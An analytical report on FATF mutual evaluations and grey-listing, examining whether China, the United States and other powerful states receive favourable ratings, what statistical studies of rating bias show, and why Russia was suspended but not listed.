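China's weak core ratings were for Recommendation 3 (the money laundering offence) and Recommendation 6 (freezing terrorists' assets). China was rated largely compliant on Recommendations 5, 10 and 20, so a drop of one grade on any of them would have led to referral. The rating for Recommendation 20, on reporting suspicious transactions, is the most open to question. The assessors' priority actions for China include fixing shortcomings in the legal criteria for these reports, and the United States was rated only partially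 compliant on this Recommendation in 2016. China's shortcomings may have been smaller, which a lawyer could check by comparing the detailed findings in the two reports.

China's most questionable outcome rating is the substantial one for understanding risk and coordinating policy. A moderate rating would have given China a ninth weak outcome and met the third criterion. The assessors had reasons for the higher rating, since officials knew the new national risk assessment well and coordination between departments, which the same outcome covers, was strong. But the assessors also found that the risk assessment concentrated on the crimes that produce dirty money and neglected how criminals launder it. They considered the central bank's understanding of risk inadequate overall, and wrote that an incomplete understanding of risk weakened several other parts of the system. A stricter team could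 have given a moderate rating on the same evidence.

Other ratings were harsher than the findings behind them might suggest. The assessors described China's legal framework for criminalising money laundering as good, yet rated it only partially compliant. One reason may be that Chinese law did not make it a separate offence for criminals to launder their own proceeds. A team determined to keep China from referral could easily have raised this rating and given it more margin on the core criterion.

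### What a near miss proves

Some countries will fall just short of a limit even when the count is honest. Protection will also tend to produce near misses, because a state's friends can stop pressing its case once its total is safe. A near miss should therefore make an observer somewhat more suspicious, but how much more depends on how often honest counting and protection would each produce one.

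Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer initially puts the chance that FATF protected China at 10 per cent. Suppose also that a country with China's weaknesses would land just below a limit, a near miss, 30 per cent of the time if protected and 10 per cent of the time if not. The probability of protection and a near miss is then 3 per cent, and the probability of honest scoring and a near miss is 9 per cent. A near miss therefore raises the observer's estimate of the chance of protection to 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. That justifies a closer look, but honest scoring is still three times as likely.

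A pattern across many countries would be stronger evidence. If powerful states were commonly protected, their results would cluster just below the limits, while those of weak states with similar systems would fall on both sides.

China's result does prove that small judgements mattered. A single generous rating on effectiveness could have changed the consequence for China, while one or two could not have changed it for the United States in its 2026 evaluation.

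### How the plenary handled the report

According to its cover note, a version of FATF's *Mutual Evaluation Report of the People's Republic of China* (2019) for official use, dated 21 March, reflects "amendments agreed by the February 2019 Plenary", so FATF members did change the draft. The note does not list the amendments or show whether any of them altered a rating.

The draft that delegations received before the plenary would show whether China was spared referral there. If the draft had nine weak outcomes or three weak core Recommendations, the plenary spared China. If its ratings were the same as the published ones, any favour came earlier, in the response to China's written comments, at the face-to-face meeting or in the assessors' own judgement.

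Members had another chance to object during the two-week check before publication, which ended on 4 April. FATF could not publish the report while its evaluation group or the plenary was considering a complaint. It published the report 13 days after the deadline, well before the next plenary, so no complaint can have reached that stage. This is some evidence that other governments found the ratings defensible. The evidence is limited because a complaint needed two backers, so a government that thought China's ratings too generous would have had to find another willing to confront Beijing.

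The United States had the most obvious motive to oppose lenient ratings for China. Marshall Billingslea, from the US Treasury, was FATF president for 2018–2019, and Xiangmin Liu, from China's central bank, was president for 2019–2020. The plenary adopted the report under Billingslea, while the United States and China were imposing tariffs on each other's goods. The American delegation seems unlikely to have helped China get better ratings as a courtesy.

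Rivalry has a limited effect on ratings, however. When changing a draft requires consensus, rivalry tends to preserve what the assessors wrote, whether strict or generous. Rivals can also share interests. The United States was itself in enhanced follow-up in 2019, and both it and China had reason to dislike a precedent for listing a very large economy. A referral would also have put China before the review group in the year a Chinese official led FATF, which could have made other members reluctant to press for one.

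Critics of China in Washington used the report against it. In June, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, published a memo criticising China's coming FATF presidency (FDD 2019). The memo cited FATF's findings on shell companies, terrorist funds and unregulated professions as proof of serious deficiencies. Whatever the assessors' leanings, their report was critical enough to embarrass China.

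The Chinese news outlet Caixin Global described the result more mildly in *China Gets Passing Grade From International Review of Its Anti-Money Laundering Efforts* (2019), though it added "with caveats" in the headline. Caixin also reported that the banking regulator had issued stricter rules the week before, requiring banks to check the backgrounds of shareholders and executives and trace the sources of their capital.

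### Re-ratings since 2020

Countries in enhanced follow-up normally report back after four plenary meetings, which put China's first report in 2020. The second and third followed in October 2021 and November 2022.

| | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant | Total of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 evaluation | 7 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| First follow-up | 7 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
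| Second follow-up | 9 | 22 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Third follow-up | 9 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The first follow-up report, which FATF summarised in *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*, raised the ratings on new technologies and on guidance to businesses, among others. The second, which FATF announced in 2021 under the same title, brought the largest improvement, an upgrade for the money laundering offence from partially to largely compliant. That left Recommendation 6 as the only core recommendation on which China had a weak rating.

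FATF raised China's ratings on proliferation sanctions and company ownership in the third follow-up report, according to *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (FATF, 2022). China had two fewer non-compliant ratings and two more partially compliant ones, so each upgrade must have been a single grade, from non-compliant to partially compliant. By comparison, FATF gave the United States a two-grade upgrade on company ownership in 2024. China's four remaining non-compliant ratings concern trusts and the non-financial professions.

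FATF re-rates a country on a Recommendation only if the country's laws, institutions or practice have changed, or if the standard has. Under the 2019 procedures, the plenary discussed the reviewing experts' conclusions on a Recommendation only if two or more delegations raised concerns, so upgrades could pass with much less debate than the original ratings. Any country could benefit from this, but governments may be slower to question an upgrade for a powerful state.

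FATF kept China in enhanced follow-up, the stricter track, after all three reports, although the plenary had discretion to move a country to the lighter track for significant progress. China still met the criteria for enhanced follow-up because it had nine weak technical ratings, one more than the threshold, and its effectiveness ratings had not changed.

Those effectiveness ratings are now old. FATF's 2019 procedures provided for a follow-up assessment five years after adoption, in which it could rate effectiveness again. China's would have been in 2024, but in August 2026 FATF's *China* page listed no follow-up later than November 2022. The United States also kept its 2016 effectiveness ratings until its next full evaluation. To detect favouritism, one would have to know whether smaller members also went without reassessment.

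### The next evaluation

China's revised anti-money-laundering law took effect in 2025, after the last follow-up report, so FATF has not yet published ratings that reflect it. FATF's assessment calendar gives June 2026 as the possible date of the assessors' visit and February 2027 for the plenary discussion. The IMF will lead the evaluation again, according to the People's Bank of China's *Chinese Delegation Attends the Second Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV*. But FATF's calendar lists a joint evaluation with two regional bodies and does not mark it as IMF-led, although it marks Austria's that way.

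China's 18 weak technical ratings in 2019 would have exceeded the fifth-round limit of 15. China had cut the total to nine before FATF adopted the new procedures in 2022. If the assessors agree with those upgrades, China should pass the technical criteria.

Effectiveness is a greater risk for China. The effectiveness limits for referral have not changed, and China was one weak outcome short of referral in 2019. FATF has since revised some of the outcomes, so the 2019 total is not exactly comparable. But if China's performance has not improved, lowering one rating from substantial to moderate could be enough for referral, and the rating for understanding risk is again the most debatable.

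## Which states are put on the FATF grey list

FATF has never put the United States or China on its grey list, which took its present form in 2010. Their absence is significant because listing is common. By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions, about half of all those committed to its standards. At least five were FATF members when they were listed: Greece, Türkiye and Argentina in 2010 and 2011, and later Iceland and South Africa. Türkiye was listed again in 2021. FATF has therefore listed about one in eight of its member countries and well over half of all other jurisdictions. The difference arises because members protect one another, run better systems, or both.

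### The list in October 2026

In June 2026 the grey list included 22 jurisdictions, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none (National Law Review, 2026), leaving 18.

| Group | On the grey list on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Least developed countries | Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan, Yemen |
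| High-income jurisdictions | British Virgin Islands, Kuwait |
| Others | Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Iraq, Kenya, Lebanon, Papua New Guinea, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam |

None of the 18 states on the grey list is a FATF member or belongs to the G20 group of large economies. Vietnam has the biggest economy among them. Russia, whose membership FATF has suspended, is not on the list.

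An earlier list looked much the same. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, counted 19 grey-listed jurisdictions in April 2021, none of them FATF members. By then, FATF and its regional bodies had evaluated 106 jurisdictions in the fourth round, including 28 FATF members. If membership had made no difference, about five of the 19 should have been members.

The date of that count slightly exaggerates the pattern. Iceland had left the list six months earlier, and FATF added Türkiye six months later, along with Jordan and Mali, according to RegReport's *Global task force updates list of jurisdictions eyed for potential money laundering* (2021). The list also changes quickly, and only Syria and Yemen were on it in both April 2021 and October 2026. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, named 11 sub-Saharan African states on the list when South Africa was still one of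 them, but by October 2026 there were four.

FATF has not always chosen countries this way. Until 2007 it ran a separate process against countries it considered uncooperative. Some complied, some complied in part and some did not comply at all, according to *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024). Members then gave the task of choosing countries to the review group, which began to work from mutual evaluation reports. This exposed FATF's own members to listing, because they undergo the same evaluations as other countries. It also made listings easier to predict. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) calls it a myth that grey-listing comes as a surprise.

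### Members and rich jurisdictions on the list

In 2019 Tom Keatinge, of the British defence think tank RUSI, wrote that FATF members had yet to "name-and-shame" one of their own. BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese news site, later quoted him when Malta faced listing. Keatinge overlooked the members that FATF had listed in 2010 and 2011, but he made a good point about incentives when he asked why members would vote to list others, knowing their own turn would come. The table shows how FATF has treated some members and wealthy jurisdictions since then.

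| Jurisdiction | FATF member | Listed | Removed | Months on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Yes | October 2019 | October 2020 | 12 |
| Malta | No | June 2021 | June 2022 | 12 |
| Türkiye | Yes | October 2021 | June 2024 | 32 |
| United Arab Emirates | No | March 2022 | February 2024 | 23 |
| South Africa | Yes | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |
| Monaco | No | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
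| Kuwait | No | February 2026 | Still listed in October 2026 | |

South Africa left the list with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, according to GRC Report's *FATF Shifts Risk Designations While High-Risk Jurisdictions Hold Steady* (2025). Neither wealth nor FATF membership guaranteed a quick exit. Côte d'Ivoire spent 24 months on the list, about as long as the United Arab Emirates and less time than Monaco, Türkiye or South Africa, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo spent 48 months on it.

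Türkiye and South Africa are the most informative cases because FATF listed them even though both are G20 members with regional influence and Türkiye is also a NATO ally of many FATF members. Türkiye's new evaluation, which FATF adopted in June 2026, shows how much it has improved. It now has only two weak technical ratings. To meet the referral test again on effectiveness, it would need a ninth weak outcome, with at least two rated low.

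Kuwait's listing fits less well with a theory that FATF spares rich states. When it listed the country in February 2026, FATF (2026) said Kuwait had made significant progress on "the vast majority" of the actions recommended in its evaluation. Kuwait's remaining plan has three items: better outreach to estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones, accurate records of company owners, and more investigations into cash crossing the border. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, which FATF listed four months later, have nine items each.

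FATF also took similar amounts of time to list the four countries it added in 2026. Counting from the adoption of each country's evaluation, it took 17 months for Papua New Guinea, 18 for Bosnia and Herzegovina, 19 for Iraq and 20 for Kuwait. Kuwait gained at most three months on the others, whereas a protected state might have gained a year or more.

FATF has more discretion once a country misses its deadlines, and it has recently used it more gently with weaker countries. All of Haiti's and Cameroon's deadlines have expired, but FATF noted their continued progress and encouraged them to finish. When Vietnam fell behind, FATF expressed "significant concern" and threatened unspecified next steps if it did not improve by the following plenary, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial regulator. FATF may have been harsher with Vietnam because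 it had done less, but Vietnam's larger economy did not prevent the warning.

None of these jurisdictions is a great power, so their listing shows only that membership, money and useful allies do not give complete protection. FATF has never put a permanent member of the UN Security Council on the grey list, although its earlier list of uncooperative countries included Russia from 2000 to 2002.

### The 2024 rule on who is reviewed first

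In October 2024 FATF changed which countries its review group examines first. Under the new rule, which FATF (2024) published on 17 October and applies from the fifth round of evaluations, a country must still meet the referral test. The group then gives it priority for active review if it is any one of the following:

- a FATF member;
- a high-income country on the World Bank's list, unless its financial sector consists of two banks or fewer;
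- a country with financial assets above $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits).

Least developed countries don't get priority unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing.

Suppose that Norland, the invented country with 16 weak technical ratings, is a middle-income country outside FATF. With broad money of $8 billion, it would meet the referral test but get no priority for review. With $12 billion and the same ratings, it would get priority. If Norland were a FATF member, the size of its financial sector would not affect its priority.

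This rule is not equally strict, because the same ratings no longer bring the same consequence, but it favours weak states. FATF's reasons are that a failing bank supervisor in a large economy endangers far more foreign money than one in a very poor country, and that very poor countries have few officials to spare for a review. The rule partly addresses the complaint that the referral test ignores scale, but it applies only after a country has failed that test, so it would not have affected the United States in 2026 or China in 2019.

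FATF expects that the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. The October 2026 list cannot confirm this forecast because its listings came from the previous round. If FATF is right, rich countries and FATF members will make up a larger share of future lists even if assessors judge them as before. A larger share of powerful states would therefore be poor evidence that assessors have become stricter with them.

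In October 2026 the plenary went further and agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, so that they can start with the reforms that matter most, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The newspaper also reported that FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said FATF would take a proportionate approach while maintaining its standards. Tailored assessments may be fairer to poor countries, but they will make comparison harder. If assessors examine fewer things in Haiti than in Germany, an outsider can no longer compare the two reports to check whether similar facts earned similar grades.

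### What statistical studies have found

Littrell's paper is the most direct statistical test of bias in FATF's ratings. He wrote it in a personal capacity while working at the central bank of The Bahamas, and that country, a small island financial centre, has reason to resent FATF. He turned each country's ratings into an average score and ranked the 106 jurisdictions from best to worst, once for technical compliance and once for effectiveness.

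Some countries placed very differently in the two rankings. The United States came 77th on technical compliance and 4th on effectiveness. Australia, Canada and New Zealand showed the same pattern, which Littrell found hard to believe. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu showed the reverse, coming 9th on technical compliance and 102nd on effectiveness.

Littrell then used regression, a method that estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. He included 61 countries with white or black majorities, which left out China and the rest of Asia. The table gives his estimates for the effectiveness ranking, where a positive number means a worse rank.

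| Factor | Estimated effect on effectiveness rank | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the size of the economy | 1 place better | No |
| Doubling income per person | 5 places better | Yes |
| Being the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand | 18 places better | No |
| Being a small island | 20 places worse | Yes |
| Having a black majority | 22 places worse | Yes |

The size of a country's economy, the closest measure of power in this analysis, had almost no effect once Littrell accounted for the other factors. He still concluded that there was a "very large bias" in favour of the four English-speaking countries. The gap between their rankings supports him, but the regression does so only weakly, because it includes just four such countries and chance could plausibly have produced a difference of 18 places. Deference to power also does not easily explain why New Zealand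 came 6th. If assessors favour these four countries, a likelier reason is that FATF's idea of an effective system resembles theirs. Littrell asks whether the ratings measure effectiveness or only how much a country looks like the United States.

His finding about black-majority countries is more robust and more troubling. It held after he controlled for income, economic size, small-island status and technical compliance. He notes that a racial difference in ratings need not come from racism. An omitted factor, such as the number of trained prosecutors, could explain some of the gap. He also admits that, by testing so many variables on 61 countries, he could be accused of forcing a result from the data.

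The island result has another possible explanation. Littrell used ratings as they stood in April 2021. If his data included technical upgrades from follow-up reports, a small state that had quickly rewritten its laws would look unusually weak in practice, because its effectiveness ratings would not have been updated. Iceland, which had just completed an action plan, ranked 10th on technical compliance and 78th on effectiveness.

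Littrell's own figures don't support another of his criticisms, his suspicion that FATF was targeting outsiders. He based it on the nine of FATF's 37 members that still had no fourth-round evaluation in 2021. FATF had evaluated the other 28, about three-quarters of its members. By his count of around 190 relevant jurisdictions, FATF and the regional bodies had evaluated only about half of the non-members.

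A larger study, *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025), links better ratings to wealth and population. It averages the fourth-round ratings of 143 jurisdictions on a scale from 1 to 4 and tests income, population, trade, legal tradition, type of government and OECD membership. Its estimates imply that doubling income per person goes with a one-grade improvement on about two of the 11 outcomes, and doubling the population with a one-grade improvement on about one.

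The study found no statistically significant effect of OECD membership, which overlaps heavily with FATF membership, but this does not rule out favouritism. Its best estimate for effectiveness is an advantage of about 0.21 points, equal to one grade on two outcomes, with a margin of error running from a small disadvantage to an advantage of one grade on six outcomes. In 2019 China was one weak outcome short of referral, so favouritism too small for the study to detect could determine whether a country goes to the review group.

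Neither team included military alliances, trade dependence or FATF membership itself in its regressions, so their results are better evidence of which kinds of country do well than of whether countries with close ties help one another.

### Capacity as a rival explanation

Poor countries would do badly even if assessors were perfectly fair. To satisfy FATF, a country needs supervisors who inspect banks, analysts who read reports of suspicious transactions and prosecutors who can follow money through several companies. The requirements in the published action plans are mostly of this kind. Kenya must increase its investigations and prosecutions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had to fund its financial intelligence unit properly before it could leave the list. Thomson reports that assessors rate 84 per cent of outcomes in the least developed countries as low, as one would expect of states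 that cannot pay for this work.

Fracassi and his co-authors explain the effect of population in a similar way. Much of the cost of a monitoring system is fixed, so a country of 300,000 people needs many of the same institutions as a country of 30 million but has far fewer taxpayers. That could explain why a rich, well-governed member like Iceland was listed.

Favouritism would produce much the same results as differences in capacity. In the same study, population mattered about three times as much for effectiveness as for technical compliance. Capacity could explain this difference, because a small state can easily copy a good law but cannot build a police force that way. Favouritism could also explain it, because assessors have more room for judgement on effectiveness and populous states tend to be powerful.

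An independent measure of performance would help separate the two. Littrell used one from the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, who approached banks around the world posing as customers, some of them obvious risks, and recorded which banks would open accounts without proper documents. Littrell sorted 87 countries into quarters by their banks' behaviour and compared the result with FATF's effectiveness ratings. FATF's ratings placed 18 white-majority countries in the best quarter and one in the worst, while the bank test placed 15 in the best and nine in the worst. In the bank test, FATF's 15 original members were spread across all four quarters, with two in the worst.

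This is the best evidence that FATF rates rich countries too generously, although it covers only one part of what FATF assesses. A country may have careless banks but excellent prosecutors, and the United States probably has both. The meaning of the large fines that American regulators impose is also disputed. FATF counts them as a sign of effectiveness, while Littrell argues that a country which keeps finding so much dirty money must have a great deal of it.

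Capacity probably explains more of who is on the list than favouritism does. The income effect appears in both studies, and a shortage of trained staff clearly affects the work FATF rates. But neither study can rule out favouritism that raises a state's ratings on one or two outcomes, which would be enough to keep a large state with middling ratings off the list.

### Claims of politics

Pakistani commentators have long accused FATF of serving Western interests. Lead Pakistan's *Influencing FATF*, an opinion piece, objects that France and the United States escaped the grey list with non-compliance rates of 25 and 22.5 per cent while Pakistan stayed on it. These rates correspond to ten and nine weak ratings out of 40, and the fourth-round threshold was 20, or 50 per cent, so neither country met that criterion. Even the highest rate in the article, Georgia's 32.5 per cent, is well below the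 threshold. The article also cites the listing of Türkiye as proof that FATF's decisions are political. If sparing one American ally and listing another both count as proof, no FATF decision could count against the claim.

The way Pakistan returned to the list gives it a better argument. According to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, FATF removed Pakistan in February 2015, citing significant progress. It listed Pakistan again in June 2018. Pakistan's regional body did not adopt the country's fourth-round evaluation until 2019, so a count of the ratings in it cannot have caused the listing. Another government probably nominated Pakistan, which is a discretionary step. A government can nominate a rival for selfish reasons and still be right about the facts. Even according to the opinion piece, Pakistan had then dealt with only four of the seven items in its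 plan.

Iran gives clearer evidence that diplomacy affects penalties. According to RUSI, FATF's members eased Iran's position on the black list in 2016, as part of the thaw after the nuclear agreement, and restored the full listing in February 2020. Iran had committed to an action plan in 2016, which gave FATF a formal basis for relief, but ten years later FATF found that Iran had still not addressed most of the plan. Members had relaxed the pressure in return for a promise, when their governments wanted better relations with Iran.

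When FATF removed the United Arab Emirates from the list in 2024, it drew the opposite complaint, that it had let a rich state off too easily. An anonymous blog post, *When Politics Shapes the Risk List*, cites a Politico report that European governments which had supported the listing later lobbied to end it. The post links this change to Europe's search for Gulf energy after Russia invaded Ukraine. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but the account fits FATF's consensus rule, which gives a country seeking removal good reason to win over every possible objector.

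FATF says it removes a country from the list once the country has completed its action plan and a visiting team has confirmed the reforms. In October 2026 Thomson gave a specific reason for each of the four countries leaving the list, such as Monaco's increased seizures of suspected criminal property. A country can also lobby while carrying out real reforms. The Emirates spent 23 months on the list and Côte d'Ivoire 24, so the length of the Emirates' stay does not suggest special treatment. It would be more useful to compare the evidence FATF accepted from the Emirates with the evidence it required of poorer countries with similar items in their plans.

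## Russia: suspended from FATF but not grey-listed

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, FATF's members could impose either of two severe penalties: suspending its membership rights or putting it on the public grey or black list. They suspended Russia a year later, but as of October 2026 they had not put it on either list. Suspension reduces a government's influence inside FATF, while a listing makes foreign banks more cautious with everyone in the country.

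### From restrictions to suspension

In March 2022 FATF announced that it was reviewing Russia's role. In June FATF barred Russia from leadership and advisory posts and from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership. Russia could also no longer supply assessors or reviewers for other countries' evaluations. In October FATF excluded Russia from project teams and from attending regional bodies' meetings as a FATF member (FATF 2022).

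FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion. It had never suspended a member before, according to the law firm Debevoise. FATF (2023) justified the suspension by stating that Russia's actions "unacceptably run counter to the FATF core principles" and grossly violated the members' commitment to international cooperation and mutual respect. It also expressed concern about reports of arms trade with countries under United Nations sanctions and about cyber-attacks from Russia, but it did not name any Recommendation that Russia had broken. FATF did not follow its ordinary route to suspension, which involves missed deadlines and a high-level mission.

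Under the suspension, Russia cannot see documents reserved for members, attend FATF meetings or contribute to FATF's work. Debevoise notes that Russia may still take part when FATF considers whether Russia has fixed its deficiencies. Russia must keep paying its financial contributions, and FATF said that it "remains accountable for its obligation to implement the FATF Standards".

Russia also kept all its rights in the Eurasian Group, a regional body whose members include China, India and several Central Asian states. In June 2024 Russia's financial intelligence unit, Rosfinmonitoring, pointed out that Russia held the group's presidency, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024).

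Because of the suspension, the Eurasian Group took over checking Russia's progress since its last evaluation, as FATF's *Russian Federation's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* explains. Experts from China, India and Uzbekistan carried out the check, according to the Eurasian Group's *On publication of the follow-up report of the Russian Federation*. They raised Russia's ratings on Recommendations 6 and 7 (sanctions on terrorism and weapons proliferation) and 25 (trusts) from partially to largely compliant, but lowered its rating on Recommendation 15 (new technologies), which FATF had updated, from compliant to partially compliant. Upgrades are common in follow-up reports, so these three do not show favouritism. But the suspension did move Russia's review to a smaller body, where Russia still had the rights it had lost in FATF.

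### Russia's ratings

Listings usually begin with poor ratings, and Russia's were fairly good. FATF evaluated the country jointly with the Eurasian Group and MONEYVAL, a European regional body, and adopted the report in October 2019. According to FATF's *The Russian Federation's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), Russia was compliant on 7 Recommendations, largely compliant on 28, partially compliant on 5 and non-compliant on none. For effectiveness, it received two high ratings, four substantial, five moderate and no low ones.

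The table sets these results beside those of the United States and China from the same round of evaluations.

| Referral criterion | Limit | US, 2016 | China, 2019 | Russia, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially or non-compliant | 20 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Such ratings among the six core Recommendations | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcomes rated low or moderate | 9, at least 2 of them low | 3, of which 1 low | 8, of which 4 low | 5, none low |
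| Outcomes rated low | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Russia's ratings were far from every threshold that could lead to grey-listing. They did not even meet the criteria for enhanced follow-up, which the United States and China both met. FATF rated Russia largely compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, after rating the other two countries non-compliant.

The report criticised Russia's rules for freezing assets linked to terrorism and weapons proliferation, which were too slow and did not bind every person and company. It also found that penalties for banks that broke the rules were neither effective nor dissuasive, and that investigators paid too little attention to complex laundering cases, especially those in which the money went abroad. The report names corruption as a major source of Russia's criminal money, which could support the view that FATF treated this last failing too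 gently. But to meet the third criterion, Russia would have needed moderate or low ratings on four more outcomes, for a total of nine, with at least two of the nine rated low. Leniency on one or two ratings could have kept China from meeting the criterion, but it cannot explain why Russia did not meet it.

After the Eurasian Group's changes, Russia had only three weak technical ratings, none of them on a core Recommendation. It therefore did not meet the numerical test for referral to FATF's review process, either before or after the invasion. The other route to referral was nomination.

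### Ukraine's case for black-listing

Ukraine's Ministry of Finance says Ukraine made submissions before the FATF plenaries of June 2022, October 2022 and February 2023, and credits these submissions with the growing restrictions on Russia. In October 2022 Ukraine's central bank asked FATF to expel Russia and to black-list it, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *FATF Suspends Russia's Membership*.

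Ukraine kept trying to get Russia listed after the suspension. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that Russia had been nominated for FATF's lists 14 times. She called the nominations a politicised Ukrainian campaign without formal grounds, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). FATF held 14 plenaries between June 2022 and October 2026, so that would be one nomination for each plenary.

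The main argument concerns Russia's dealings with North Korea and Iran, both blacklisted. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*, the Ukrainian finance ministry says that Russia trades arms and fuel with North Korea in breach of UN sanctions. It also says that Russia has sold fighter jets to Iran, bought Iranian drones and linked its banking system to Iran's. If that is right, Russia's absence from the list weakens the countermeasures that FATF asks governments to take against Iran and North Korea, because a large economy with banking links to them offers a way around those measures.

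One objection is that FATF lists countries for weak financial controls, and that buying drones is foreign policy. This objection is weaker against the accusation that Russia buys weapons from North Korea, because a government that does so is unlikely to be freezing its own suppliers' assets, as Recommendation 7 requires. The Eurasian Group still raised Russia's rating on this Recommendation, but technical ratings do not measure how a government behaves.

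### What later plenaries did

FATF accepted part of Ukraine's account a year after the suspension. In a statement of 23 February 2024, FATF (2024) noted Russia's "growing financial connectivity" with countries under countermeasures, and risks of proliferation financing and ransomware attacks. It asked all jurisdictions to remain vigilant and said many members were taking their own protective measures. It did not list Russia, and Ukraine's finance ministry criticised the omission, according to UNN's *The FATF acknowledged the growth of risks associated with russia*.

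Ukraine pressed again for Russia to be black-listed at the October 2024 plenary and failed. FATF has said less about Russia in public since then. In its summary of the October 2025 plenary, FATF (2025) reported in one line that the suspension stood and referred readers to the February 2024 statement. It did the same in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and in June. FATF ministers also confirmed the suspension in an April 2026 declaration, according to Мінфін's *FATF ухвалила декларацію про посилення боротьби зі схемами рф та Ірану* (2026). The Tribune reported that the plenary agreed in October to continue the suspension.

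*Почему Россия выпала из поля зрения FATF*, an article on the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, blames this fading attention on the passivity of Ukraine's own financial monitoring agency. It notes that the agency's head was under suspicion of corruption. Poor diplomacy may have hurt Ukraine's case, but Polyakova's count suggests that the requests never stopped. A simpler explanation is that FATF members had already failed to agree and saw little prospect of agreeing.

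### Who is said to have resisted

The most detailed account of the October 2024 discussions is a Reuters report, reproduced in Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024). Three unnamed sources said that countries including China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had rejected the proposal, and two sources added Brazil. One source said that members had instead postponed the proposal to gather more evidence. FATF declined to comment.

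Later accounts broadly agree. RBC-Ukraine's *EU to blacklist Russia over money laundering* (2025), citing Politico, attributes the failure to resistance from the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia. The Polish research centre OSW says in *Russia added to the EU's 'blacklist' of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025) that countries cooperating closely with Russia blocked repeated Western attempts to list it. Neither names a witness, so both may be repeating the 2024 reporting rather than confirming it.

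There is therefore good evidence that members disagreed, and it fits Ukraine's own admission that consensus was difficult to reach. The list of objectors is less certain, since it comes from anonymous people who had attended or heard about a closed meeting and may have wanted to embarrass the governments they named. The exact list also matters less than it would under majority voting, because one objector was enough to prevent consensus.

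The Russian state agency TASS described the same meeting differently. Its article *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* reported that FATF had found "no objective reasons" to black-list Russia. If Reuters is right, this overstates what happened, because a failure to agree is not a finding in Russia's favour.

Russia had been out of FATF's decision-making since June 2022, so it depended on other governments to block the listing. Banks in China and India handle payments for trade with Russia, and FATF would have asked them to examine those payments more closely if it had black-listed Russia. The Chinese and Indian governments may have been protecting that trade as much as they were protecting Russia.

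South Africa's reported position is also revealing because the country was itself on the grey list at the time. DW's *Anti-money laundering group FATF suspends Russia* (2023) reported that FATF grey-listed South Africa and Nigeria on the day it suspended Russia. Unlike a suspended member, a grey-listed member still has a say in FATF's decisions.

### What each penalty costs

The American law firm Debevoise says the suspension has no direct effect on businesses. Rosfinmonitoring, a Russian government agency, likewise said that it placed no restrictions on financial institutions in Russia or abroad, and the two have little reason to agree on this unless it is true.

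A FATF listing affects a country through the way banks treat it, even though FATF calls for stricter checks only on black-listed countries. DW reported that grey-listing can discourage investment and make it harder for a state to borrow, although South Africa's treasury expected only a limited effect. After Nigeria was grey-listed on 24 February 2023, Nigerian companies with no part in their government's shortcomings could face more questions from foreign banks. Russia's suspension, announced the same day, gave those banks a general warning but no new status to enter in their risk assessments.

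A listing would have added to the heavy Western sanctions already on Russia, because those sanctions mostly name particular people and companies, and many large economies do not apply them. China, India and the United Arab Emirates have, however, committed to FATF's standards, so a black-listing would have had most effect in countries that still trade freely with Russia. Polyakova made the same point from the Russian side when she told the committee that a good result in the next evaluation mattered for business with "friendly" countries.

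Suspension is still a real loss for a government that wants to shape the rules, because Russia must follow FATF's standards but can no longer help write them. Russia joined FATF in 2003 and helped build its network in the Eurasian region.

### The European Union's separate list

The European Union (EU) keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which until recently followed FATF's closely. On 3 December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Russia to the list. The decision took effect on 29 January 2026 after neither the European Parliament nor any member state objected, according to Finance.ua's *ЄС визнав росію країною з високим ризиком відмивання коштів*. Banks and other regulated businesses in the EU must now apply stricter checks to business relationships and transactions involving Russia.

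The European Commission gave its reasons in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025). It found that Rosfinmonitoring was not independent, because the agency answers directly to the president, and that Russia had restricted cooperation with "unfriendly countries", including many EU members. It also found that recent reforms had made company ownership harder to trace, and that Russia's rules on crypto-assets fell short of FATF's standards. The Commission also raised Russia's cooperation with North Korea but could not rely on it, because EU law provides no basis for action on proliferation financing until July 2027.

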